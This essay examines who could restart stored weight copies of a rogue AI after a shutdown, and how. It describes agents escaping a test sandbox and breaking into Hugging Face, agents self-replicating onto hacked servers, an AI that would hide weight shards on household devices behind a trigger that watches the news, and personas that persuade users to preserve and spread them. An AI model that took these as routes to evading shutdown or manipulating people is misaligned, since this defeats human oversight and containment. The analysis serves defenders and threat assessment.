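# Who would restart stored copies of a rogue AI, and why the copies cannot restart themselves

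## Stored copies of a rogue AI and why they matter after a shutdown

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and against the wishes of those responsible for it. Suppose one has been at large for some months, and governments and companies have now found and stopped every running copy, but a thousand disks around the world still hold the file from which those copies ran. Some of the disks belong to people who saved the file on purpose, and others are in rented servers whose customers do not know it is there. None of these stored copies is running, but the AI could return if one were restarted.

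A stored copy of a rogue AI is a file that cannot start itself, so a person or a machine that is already running has to load and run it. The danger from a thousand disks holding such copies therefore depends on who has them, what those people want, and which other machines can reach the disks.

### What the disks hold

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around a language model, which takes in text and computes what should come next. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is good. The weights determine how the model responds to any input. On a disk, they are a large but ordinary file, as inert as a folder of photographs. Running the model, which engineers call inference, requires a computer to load the weights into memory and use them to compute an output from an input.

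Text alone cannot move money or break into servers. To do those things, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions, a memory, tools such as a command line, and a loop in which it can act, look at the result and act again. A model running in a scaffold that lets it take actions over many steps is called an agent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents install working copies of a model on other computers, which required transferring the weights, the inference software and the scaffold. Even when a copy could answer requests, it still needed a prompt, the written instruction that gives an agent something to do, and a command to start before it could continue the work.

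A stored copy is a saved set of weights that no machine is running. Its holder is the person or organisation that has it, knowingly or not. Restarting it means loading it and running it as an agent able to act on the world. Somebody could use a stored copy to make a rogue AI again, but the copy is not itself a rogue AI because it is not operating.

A restarted agent might also have less to work with than the one that was shut down. Weights hold the abilities and inclinations that training produced. The agent's plans, notes on earlier attempts, passwords and money were in the scaffold or on other people's computers, and a thorough shutdown may have wiped them out. An agent started from the weights alone could be as skilled as the original but have no record of what the original did, unless someone had kept the logs and fed them back in.

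### The reservoir

Stored copies of a rogue AI could act as what epidemiologists call a reservoir, a place where a disease persists between outbreaks. Yellow fever can disappear from a city and return because monkeys in the forest still carry the virus. Similarly, a rogue AI's running population, meaning all the copies operating at a given time, could fall to zero and later grow back from stored copies.

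Erasing most of the stored copies of a rogue AI leaves fewer people able to restore it, but it can still be restored from a single remaining copy. If an engineer wiped 999 of a thousand disks, each holding a complete copy, someone with the last disk could still restart the AI. If the restarted AI could copy itself, that one restart would be enough to begin rebuilding the population.

Stored copies of a rogue AI are more like smallpox than yellow fever. The yellow fever virus keeps multiplying in monkeys, and mosquitoes carry it to new hosts without anyone's decision. Smallpox has not circulated since the 1970s, and the virus that two laboratories still keep frozen stays there unless someone takes it out. Weights on a disk likewise do not multiply or spread by themselves, so someone has to start them. The main exception is a trigger, an ordinary program that starts a stored copy when a set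 condition is met. Nobody has to decide anything at that point, because a person or the AI itself made the decision earlier.

Most company efforts to stop rogue AI deal with running copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button could turn off a strong AI system, because such systems run across many computers. Companies are instead building layers of defence that detect a misbehaving agent, halt it and cut off its resources. One product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A stored copy has no session to stop and is using no credentials, so this kind of kill switch could work perfectly and still leave the copy intact on disk.

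### Containment and threat neutralization

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses this gap. It takes its definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026): nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps.

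Containment stops a rogue AI's activity by attacking the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power the AI needs to operate. It can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as the AI can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralization then removes whatever could resume the activity, and must be complete before anyone lifts the containment measures. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, the danger is likely to return at nearly its earlier size.

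Stored copies of a rogue AI matter after a shutdown because they can outlast it. A file on a disk costs almost nothing to keep and lasts for years, but a severe shutdown would be hard to sustain. The mildest containment measures isolate particular systems, while the most severe shut down power and production, which could harm medical care, food and water for billions of people. The pressure to switch things back on would be enormous, and a contained AI would probably lie low in the meantime, which would make restoring the infrastructure tempting. Gruetzemacher writes that leaving some of the measures in place indefinitely would be one sure way to keep the AI from returning, and that replacing the affected networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence. Gruetzemacher also doubts that anyone would go that far unless the damage had already come close to existential.

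An AI working against its controllers might prepare for a shutdown. In Gruetzemacher's main example, it splits its weights across many household devices beforehand and leaves a trigger that monitors the news for signs that containment is ending. Gruetzemacher concedes that the computing load and delays might be excessive.

The warning is most convincing where agents are still running behind a severed network, or where machines will restart them by default once the power is back. If only inert files remain, lifting containment makes a restart possible again, but a person, a trigger or another AI still has to carry it out. The defenders would also have had time to study the first outbreak and close the holes it used. Weights saved before the attempt failed do not contain the lessons from that failure that Gruetzemacher expects a revived AI to bring back. The new agent would have to get them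 from outside, for instance from whatever the trigger had collected.

The cases above are hypothetical, but a much smaller one has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, by July 23 the company had reported all work with the family of research models involved as shut down and had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference of the model at issue and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, a little-used one that the earlier sweep had missed. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also left open running such models again, one workload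 at a time and under guardrails.

The shutdown left stored copies with OpenAI, which knew what they were and could still switch the models off, so they were not a rogue population like the copies on the thousand disks. Six days after reporting the family shut down, OpenAI found a version it had missed, even though it was searching its own machines and had full access to them. Stored copies on strangers' disks would be harder to find, because they produce no traffic and nobody has a right of access to all of them.

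An opinion essay, *…but have the weights left the server?*, asked OpenAI to show that no copy had escaped and was running elsewhere. The essay gives no evidence of an escape and says one doesn't seem all that likely. The request is reasonable but would be hard to meet in full. Logs can show that no large transfer left a monitored system, but the agents in this incident had got past several of the controls meant to confine them.

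### The rogue replication threat model

Concern about AI systems that spread and survive on their own predates the incident. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its rogue replication threat model, which Air and colleagues summarise as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. METR had also described "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar threat models, and that METR's informed the safety tests that the leading developers ran. These models divided the danger into acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), replication worried people so much because once an AI can reliably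 copy itself, shutting down servers no longer works as a remedy, and the copies that are best at evading detection, earning money and resisting interference crowd out the rest. All of these accounts are about running copies, and stored copies become the main concern only after defenders have shut the running ones down.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies than they once did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, at first listed replication among the abilities that would trigger a tier of protections called ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, of 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, of 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from the tracked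 risks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

Meanwhile, AI agents became better at hacking servers and installing models on them in laboratory tests. In experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, hacked a server and installed a working model on it in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81%. The agents were following instructions, and each server had a deliberately easy flaw and no defences. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed another developer's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). The results therefore do not prove that the companies were wrong to relax their thresholds, but they make it harder to argue that models lack the skill. This matters for stored copies because an agent that can install a model on a hacked server could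 also install one that it finds on a disk.

### What anyone has observed

There is no known case of anyone reviving a rogue AI from a stored copy, or of a rogue population that defenders had to eradicate. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classified incidents up to October 2026. By then, AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement. Full escape was still hypothetical, though in Sourbut's view perhaps not far off. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that, as far as he knew, nobody had made a language model copy itself from machine to machine outside a laboratory, with the model running on the machines it infects.

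The evidence about restarts is indirect, and its quality varies. The best evidence comes from real events that share some feature with a restart, such as OpenAI's shutdown, but that feature may not be the one that matters. Experiments like those of Air and colleagues measure whether an AI can do something when told to, on targets the experimenters prepared. Simple calculations can show how the risk changes with the number of holders of copies or their willingness to restart them, but the results depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

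Scenarios are even weaker evidence. In "Rogue Replication Timeline", a variant of the forecasting story *AI 2027*, self-replicating AIs spread from mid-2026 and push the great powers to cooperate. Such a story can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Mid-2026 passed with a serious break-out but no known population of self-replicating AIs like the one in the story.

Bengio and colleagues describe a general form of this difficulty, which they call the evidence dilemma. Evidence about AI risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. The dilemma is sharper than usual for stored copies, because the first direct evidence would be a rogue AI that had already been restarted.

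Researchers can now study who would have the motive and opportunity to restart a stored copy. The forum post *You can't just unplug superintelligence* describes a capable AI that talks a curious hobbyist into running its code again after a shutdown. A stored copy cannot talk to anyone, so the AI would have to persuade the hobbyist before the shutdown, or another system that is still running would have to do it. Either way, someone or something else has to restart the copy, and there are four groups to consider: people attached to the AI or convinced of its cause, people who expect to make money from it, researchers and hobbyists (along with people who don't know they have a copy), and other AI systems.

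## What has to happen before a stored copy runs

A stored copy can run only if its set of weights is complete and a person or another AI system supplies the rest: inference software that can read the weights, enough memory to hold them, electric power, and a scaffold with instructions. To act on the world, the agent also needs a network connection, accounts and, before long, money. Companies and hobbyists do this setup every day with models that nobody considers dangerous, and their published notes are the best guide to how hard a restart would be.

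Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful stand-in for a large rogue AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A rogue AI that had to run on hacked machines might be far smaller, and who could restart it would depend largely on its size.

### A complete file and software that can read it

A large model's weights are split across many files. When Hyperstack, a company that rents out computers, downloaded Kimi K3, it received 96 files totaling 1,560.94 GB. Standard inference software stops with an error if one of them is missing. A skilled engineer might patch a damaged model well enough to run, but only after someone notices the damage. Publishers therefore often provide a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file. *Qwen3.6-27B for NInfer*, by neroued, includes one for a compressed version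 of a smaller model. Anyone can recompute the code from their own copy and compare the two to see whether the copy is intact. The holder of a rogue AI's weights may have nothing to compare them with.

The inference software has to perform exactly the calculation the weights were trained for, and new models often change that calculation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, redesigned part of its working-memory management for the model. On release day, the model ran in vLLM only from ready-made software packages that included several unreleased components. The setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, also calls for a recent generation of driver, the software through which a computer controls its graphics cards. Many models come with a text template that arranges the prompt's instructions, questions and tool results in the order used in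 training. Kimi K3 comes with a Python program for this instead, and a holder who had the weights without the program would have to reconstruct it.

A user's report on Moonshot AI's page for the model shows that loading can fail even when the cards have enough memory. The user had two machines, each with eight 141 GB H200 cards. Split evenly, the weights should have taken about 98 GB per card. vLLM filled 130 GB, apparently because it copied some of the weights to every card instead of dividing them, which left too little memory to run the model. Doubling the number of cards barely helped. SGLang, a rival program, loaded the same files at 103 GB per card and worked after the user fixed a network setting and moved a temporary folder.

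These difficulties arose with a model whose makers wanted people to run it. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model from a closed company, there might be no public inference software for it and no public description of its calculation. A backup of a whole server on which the rogue AI had been running would be easier to turn into a working agent than the weights alone, because an AI that had installed itself there would also have installed the software it needed.

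### Memory, power and rent

A model runs fast only when its weights are in the memory of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Engineers estimate the memory needed by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes each one takes up. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-27B* lists 27.78 billion parameters for Alibaba's model of that name, which at two bytes each take up about 56 GB. That fits on one card with 80 GB, and Air and colleagues ran the model on one such card.

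Larger models usually store most of their parameters at lower precision to save space. A trillion parameters at half a byte each take up 500 GB. Six 80 GB cards hold only 480 GB, so the weights alone require at least seven.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and longer text takes more. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 555 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the page of a slimmed-down version. Seven 80 GB cards would have 5 GB to spare, and four H200s would have 9 GB, which the page says leaves no usable working memory. Merging parts of the model reduced it to 422 GB, but the page recommends the full version to anybody with room for it. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists a requirement of about 640 GB in total, or eight 80 GB cards.

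| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Cards | Total memory on the cards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.78 billion | about 56 GB at two bytes each | 1 A100 | 80 GB | Air and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | about 555 GB | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | vLLM |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | user report, Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Hyperstack |

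Compression can shrink a small model much further. The version of Qwen3.6-27B that neroued published is 17.5 GB, less than a third of its size at two bytes per weight, and would fit in the memory of a high-end gaming card. A holder without enough graphics cards for a big model can also keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, or even read them from disk as the model runs. This makes the model very slow, which matters less to someone asking it a question than to an agent trying to evade the people hunting it.

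Once the hardware and software are ready, starting even a very large model takes minutes. The user with sixteen H200s waited 13 minutes, about 11 of them for the weights to load into memory. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering 11 minutes after launching the software on 32 rented H100s, which cost $64 an hour. At that price, one copy costs $1,536 a day, or about $46,000 for 30 days. Somebody has to pay that, and the rental company has a record of the customer and can turn the machines off.

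Large models also need much more power than small ones. A desktop computer with one card runs from a household socket, while thirty-two cards need the power supply and cooling of a data centre. If a shutdown kept the data centres switched off, a model like Kimi K3 would be almost unusable, but anyone with a good computer and electricity could still run a 27-billion-parameter model.

### An answer, an agent and a population

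A news report that someone "revived" a rogue AI could refer to any of three events, some far more dangerous than others.

The least dangerous way to run a stored copy is to have it only answer prompts with text. A laboratory could question a rogue AI's weights this way on an isolated machine for years without restarting it as an agent. The model could then affect the outside world mainly through the people reading its answers, who might do what the answers suggest.

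An agent also needs a scaffold, tools and an instruction. Without a network connection, it can damage only the machine it runs on. If it has a connection but no accounts, it has to open or steal some, and it needs income to keep running past the first bill. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), a forum post about self-copying agents, lists ways people have tried to make agents pay for themselves, including prediction markets, small freelance work, new crypto tokens and applying for ordinary jobs. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though eggsyntax finds it very hard to separate results from hype. A willing person can make all this unnecessary by giving the agent a credit card.

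A population re-establishes itself only if copies start further copies faster than defenders stop them. One successful agent is a long way from that, particularly if the model is large. Every independent copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs its own cards, at least eight of the types with the most memory, according to vLLM, and sixteen or more of older types. A single loaded copy can serve many agents at once, but slowly. When the user with sixteen H200s sent it 54 requests at the same time, it produced about 147 tokens (words or parts of words) a second in total, or fewer than three for each request. Dozens of slow agents could share one set of weights, but they would all stop when somebody switched off the two machines. To survive as a population, they would have to run in places that no single person can switch off.

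Each event depends on the one before, so somebody getting the file to produce text is more likely than a working agent, and a working agent is more likely than a new population. Defenders would also have time to intervene between these events. It is unclear how much time, because that depends on how quickly the agent finds machines and how closely anyone is watching.

### What the weights leave out

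Running a model does not change its weights, because the inference software only reads them. An AI that spent six months at large would have the same weights on the last day as on the first, unless it or somebody else had trained it further. Anything it found out in those months would be in its notes or in the GPUs' working memory, which empties when the power goes off. On each of the sixteen H200s, the working memory for Kimi K3 came to about 8 GB, enough for some 309,000 tokens.

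A restarted agent would lack the original's memories, instructions and stolen passwords, and would not know that anyone had shut it down. With internet access, it could read about its past, since a rogue AI that alarmed governments would have received a lot of press coverage and perhaps been the subject of published investigations. It would then know its history about as well as an informed member of the public. The old passwords would be harder to recover, and many would no longer work.

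The weights may not contain whatever made the AI go rogue. Suppose a fraudster instructs an ordinary open-weight model to earn money, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and then loses control of it. This rogue agent has the same weights that thousands of people have downloaded for harmless purposes, and anyone who starts a stored copy with a different instruction gets an ordinary assistant. Defenders who want to stop this agent from coming back should look for the prompt and the person who wrote it.

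The models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' experiments were standard Qwen models following a prompt. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from machine to machine. Much depended on the prompt and on chance. The experimenters presented the task in various ways, for instance as a security test, a competition or research, and the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

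A model may instead misbehave because of how it was trained, for instance because training rewarded something its developers did not intend. The tendency is then in the weights, so it can come back even when the holder of a copy means no harm. The holder might ask for help with some accounts and get an agent that starts looking for a way off the machine.

In many real cases, training would probably have left a tendency that only some prompts bring out. A holder could run such a model for weeks and see nothing wrong, so good behaviour after a restart would not prove that the weights were harmless. Investigators would still want to find out early how much of the trouble came from the weights, because tracking down a thousand disks would achieve very little if it all came from a prompt.

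### Can a copy start with nobody there?

A copy stored on a disk in a drawer cannot run, because the disk has no power. Plugging it in changes little, because a computer does not automatically load a file of weights it finds on a new disk. A restart may become harder over the years. The compressed model that neroued published opens only in a program called NInfer, and a file like that is of little use to someone who can no longer find the program or a machine that runs it. Weights in a common format would stay usable for longer, since engineers keep old software in archives and can write new software for a well-documented model.

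#### A server that resumes its jobs

A server that loses power in the middle of its work is much closer to restarting itself. Operators set important programs to start again automatically so that they don't have to get up at night whenever a machine reboots. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* includes this setting in its ordinary launch command, which tells Docker, the program that runs the software package, to start it again after a crash or reboot unless somebody has deliberately stopped it. If defenders cut the electricity to a building and later restored it, a server configured like this would load the model's weights again within minutes, without anyone having to start the model by hand.

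That command would bring back only the inference software, which then waits for requests. An agent would return only if somebody had also set its scaffold to restart and the scaffold had saved its instructions and notes to disk. It would also need working accounts and, if the server was rented, a customer still paying for it. An operator who wanted an agent to run for months would set it up this way. A machine that has only lost power may therefore run the agent again when power returns. If somebody has stopped the program and removed the automatic start, the machine is more like the disk in the drawer.

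#### Files that run code when someone opens them

Opening some files of weights can run code. For years many developers saved models with pickle, a general-purpose format of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding what it stores, and those steps can include running a program. *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement by the developers of PyTorch, a leading AI software library, calls this inherently unsafe. It cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who attacked a large training cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into saved models. A person who opened a pickle file of a rogue AI just to look at it could start the model if the file contained code to do so.

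Hugging Face created a format called safetensors to remove this danger. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file in this format as a short header followed by raw numbers, with no executable code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* summarises an outside security audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The audit did find that missing checks allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. PyTorch also made its own loading function safer by having it accept, by default since version 2.6, little beyond plain numbers and the structures that hold them.

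Neither change removes all the danger. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* reports a flaw in that safer loading method that could let a specially made file run code, and PyTorch's documentation page *torch.load* still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. A safe format for the weights also doesn't protect against the programs that come with them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the successor to Kimi K3, offers the weights as safetensors, but its sample code turns on a setting that lets the model's accompanying Python code run on the user's machine.

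Even in the worst of these formats, the code runs only after a person or a program opens the file. But a person who opens the file just to inspect it also starts the code. This matters most for the people most likely to open such a file, such as investigators, who may well be using machines powerful enough to run the model. On an ordinary laptop, the hidden code could do harm of its own or contact another computer, but it could not fit 1,561 GB of weights into memory. Weights fresh from training contain no such code, so a person or the AI itself would have had to add it while the AI was still running.

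#### A program that watches the news

Gruetzemacher's trigger is the most ambitious way to restart a stored copy without a person. It is a program that monitors the news and, when containment seems to be ending, sends a prompt the AI wrote in advance to household devices where pieces of the weights are hidden. The devices then run the model together. The program needs credentials for every device that holds a piece. Gruetzemacher writes that getting these in bulk would take long-term planning and great skill at hacking or persuasion, and that a hostile AI could be expected to prepare in this way.

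A rough calculation shows how fragile the plan would be with a large model. If the AI put each of Kimi K3's 96 files on a different device, and each device had a 99% chance of still being in place, connected and unaltered when the files were needed, the chance that all 96 were available would be about 38%. At 95% per device, it would be less than 1%. Duplicates would improve the odds considerably, but the calculation assumes that devices fail independently, and one software update from a manufacturer could change thousands of them on the same day.

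Speed is the other difficulty. If each device held a consecutive slice of the model, every token would have to pass through all 96 devices in turn. At 30 milliseconds per hand-over, one token would take almost three seconds and a 500-token answer about 24 minutes, not counting computing time. The user with two data-centre machines got nearly 17 tokens a second. An agent running on the 96 devices could still send an e-mail or rent a proper server, so the delay does not make the plan impossible.

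Both objections are weaker for smaller models. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters takes up 17.5 GB, so it does not need splitting, and one home computer with a good graphics card could hold it and run it at a useful speed. The trigger would then be a small program on the same machine. Coming back this way would be much easier for a less capable AI than for a very capable one, at least while the most capable models remain so large.

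In either version, the stored weights do nothing until the trigger acts, and the trigger is running software. It has to be on a machine that has power, or that will restart the program when power returns. It needs a connection to read the news, its passwords must still work, and nobody can have removed it by wiping, updating or replacing the machine. Defenders are more likely to find a trigger than a disk in a drawer, because the trigger uses a processor and makes connections, although a small program on a home computer would be easy to overlook. The trigger could also misread the news and act too early, while the network was still under close watch.

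A trigger helps the AI because it can start a copy after the AI has stopped, without anyone having to be willing to start it then. But the copy still depends on somebody having chosen to set up the trigger earlier, and on a working machine that nobody has cleaned since. Once no such machine is left, a person or another AI has to start the copy.

### Agents stored as text

Everything so far assumes that the AI's abilities and its identity are in one file. Many agents instead use a scaffold on one computer that sends requests to a model running in a company's data centre. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became very popular in early 2026, works like this. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a handful of text files describing its character and aims, which eggsyntax puts at about 50 KB in total. Kimi K3's weights take up as much space as 31 million such sets of files. The rest of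 the agent's software is free to download, and the model belongs to somebody else.

Copying an OpenClaw agent is easy. In an example from eggsyntax, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to create the server, downloads OpenClaw, copies over its own text files and starts the new instance. Uploading the files, including its history and to-do lists, would take about a second. The small servers that some hosting companies offer for free are enough, because the heavy computing happens elsewhere.

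A dormant agent of this kind is a folder of text, and like a file of weights, it can't start itself. A person or a trigger has to put the folder into a scaffold and connect it to a model. This takes little hardware compared with restarting a large model, since an old laptop and an account with a model provider are enough. The folder can also hold the agent's instructions, its notes on what it was doing and perhaps its passwords, none of which are in the weights. Whoever restarts the agent years later can connect it to a newer model and make it more capable than it was when it stopped, whereas stored weights remain only as capable as they were when saved.

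The agent depends on other people's services for as long as it runs. eggsyntax lists the points where somebody could cut it off: the company hosting the server, the model provider, the payment systems it uses, and security flaws in the scaffold itself. None of these is a reliable way to stop it. The agent can switch providers or disguise its requests, and if it uses an open-weight model on a machine that no company controls, there may be no provider to cut it off. eggsyntax thought Moltbunker, a project that advertised hosting for agents without any gatekeeper, looked like a crypto scam, but found it quite plausible that a working equivalent would exist within a year. By eggsyntax's account, shutting down such an agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, and the expected harm is closer to that of computer viruses than to that of an advanced model that has escaped with its own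 weights.

An agent like this has no weights of its own, so defenders who destroyed every suspicious weight file they could find would still miss it. The company whose model it used could block its account, but would keep running the same model for everyone else. Anyone who still had the 50 KB of text could open a new account and try again.

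## People who would restart a copy out of attachment or conviction

Some people might restart a stored copy without expecting to gain anything from it. Some might miss the AI as they would miss a friend. Others might never have talked to it but think that shutting it down wronged it and that somebody should put this right. Still others might believe that AI should eventually replace humanity, and see a rogue AI as an early attempt.

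One person can have all three motives, but they lead to different behaviour. Someone who misses an AI wants to talk to it again and may be content with a good imitation. Someone who thinks that deleting an AI is like killing it may only want the file kept safe, and could hold a copy for years without running it. Evidence that the AI had hurt people would deter most of those who miss it, but might not deter someone who thinks humanity should make way for AI.

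### How common the motives are

Nobody seems to have surveyed people on whether they would restart an AI after a shutdown, so the size of each group is unknown. Attachment is the best-documented motive. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many found unusually warm, users protested publicly for months under the hashtag #keep4o.

The same protest gives a rough idea of how common the moral motive is. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite demand, 12.23% raised rights and welfare. That category combines the rights of AI with the rights of its users, so the share of posts claiming that OpenAI had wronged the model itself must be smaller, by an unknown amount. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has not yet tested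 how reliably it classified demands.

Surveys about AI minds don't settle who would restart a copy either. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what AI researchers and the public believe about whether AI systems have experiences. Someone can believe that they do and still want a rogue AI to stay off, much as an animal lover may accept that a vet has to put down a dangerous dog.

Some people who want AI to succeed humanity hold meetings, but nobody has counted how many people share this view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes ideas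 of AI succession as gaining momentum and cites Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead.

Few of these people would obviously want to restart a rogue AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Many at the New York symposium thought AIs could become our moral superiors, but an AI that had just robbed and injured people would be a poor candidate. The motive matters mainly because people who hold it in its extreme form would not be deterred by proof that the AI is dangerous.

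### Spiral Personas

In 2025 many people began saving AI personas, the stable characters that a model takes on, shaped by its prompts and training, so that they could bring them back later. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described personas that presented themselves as newly awakened and convinced their users to help more of them appear. Most arose in conversations with GPT-4o. Lopez called them Spiral Personas because they often wrote about spirals.

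Lopez found the cases by searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites by hand, without AI assistance. There were almost no cases before January 2025, and the number jumped at the start of April. In a typical case, a person reported that their AI had awakened, introduced it to others on Reddit, and then published texts the two had written together, with the AI doing most of the writing. These people included grandmothers, teenagers, homeless people and successful software developers, and most were not psychotic. Lopez considered many cases benign but most harmful to the user, mainly because the persona reinforced false beliefs.

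Users passed on two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to call up a Spiral Persona in somebody else's conversation. Lopez tried a few, and they worked about half the time, even on GPT-5, which these communities considered much less receptive. A "spore" is a collection of information that defines a particular persona, so that users can bring it back in a new conversation or on a different model. Users shared guides that were detailed enough for people with no technical training to make spores. Most kept their spores to themselves, though some spread them widely.

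A spore is much like the folder of text behind an OpenClaw agent. Many people with no special skills deliberately made spores to prepare for a restart.

Lopez keeps spores too, and began archiving them in encrypted form as a gesture of goodwill after decoding an exchange in which two personas committed themselves to non-violence and the preservation of life. Lopez invited readers to send in their own spores and hoped, if funding came, to run the archived personas together in a community. Lopez also warns in the article that some of these personas might be an early attempt at takeover, so a person can take the danger seriously and still want to keep the copies.

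Someone who doubts that the personas are anyone at all could still feel obliged to restart a copy, as a rough calculation in the article shows. Lopez estimates that users opened 15.8 billion GPT-4o conversations between April and August 2025. If each had a 0.01% chance of involving something like a person, the expected number of persons would be 1.58 million. Nobody can measure that probability, and the total depends on it, but this kind of reasoning could persuade a conscientious holder who thinks the AI very probably cannot suffer.

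Users' reasons for helping their personas are less clear. A commenter on Lopez's article suggested that the users saw themselves as giving something like humanitarian aid to fellow beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided at worst. Lopez agreed that most acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought they were also driven by a sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. Both based their views on posts, many of them written by an AI, and neither had interviewed the users.

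The sample cannot show how common any of this was. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, which partly explains why the cases resemble one another. The sample also leaves out people who talked to a persona in private and never posted about it. Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, this list may mostly describe who writes about these experiences on Reddit. The sample does show that some people will save an AI character and publish instructions for bringing it back, often at the AI's own suggestion.

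### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who fought for GPT-4o were a larger group, and most of them were not involved with spirals. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers a few days later because users protested. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

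*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post, and found emotional attachment in 402 (27%) and practical dependence, such as relying on GPT-4o as a creative partner, in 192 (13%). Some users wrote that they were grieving and had not been able to say goodbye. Others credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression.

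The 27% is a share of protest posts from only 381 accounts, not of GPT-4o's users. Lai also points out that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their feelings. Still, there is reason to think the attachment is sincere. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system they had relied on and might grieve as they would for a friend.

Other people joined in because they were angry at having no say. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The share expressing grief did not clearly differ between the two groups. If a government seized stored copies of a rogue AI from private computers, it might provoke the same anger, and some holders could protect their copies because they resented the seizure, not because they cared about the AI.

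Most protesters wanted the service back, and far fewer asked for the weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, reported 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep GPT-4o available. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition that asked OpenAI to release the weights under a non-commercial research licence, had 472. Another petition for the weights had 1,234 signatures on the day after the retirement, according to Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026). In Wu's much larger collection, only 976 posts, or 3.54% of those with a definite demand, asked for long-term preservation, open weights or some other means of independent use.

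Demand for the weights continued after the retirement. In late July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called on OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version or, if it could not decide yet, to at least promise publicly not to delete it. Campaigners also pointed to Anthropic, which has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded.

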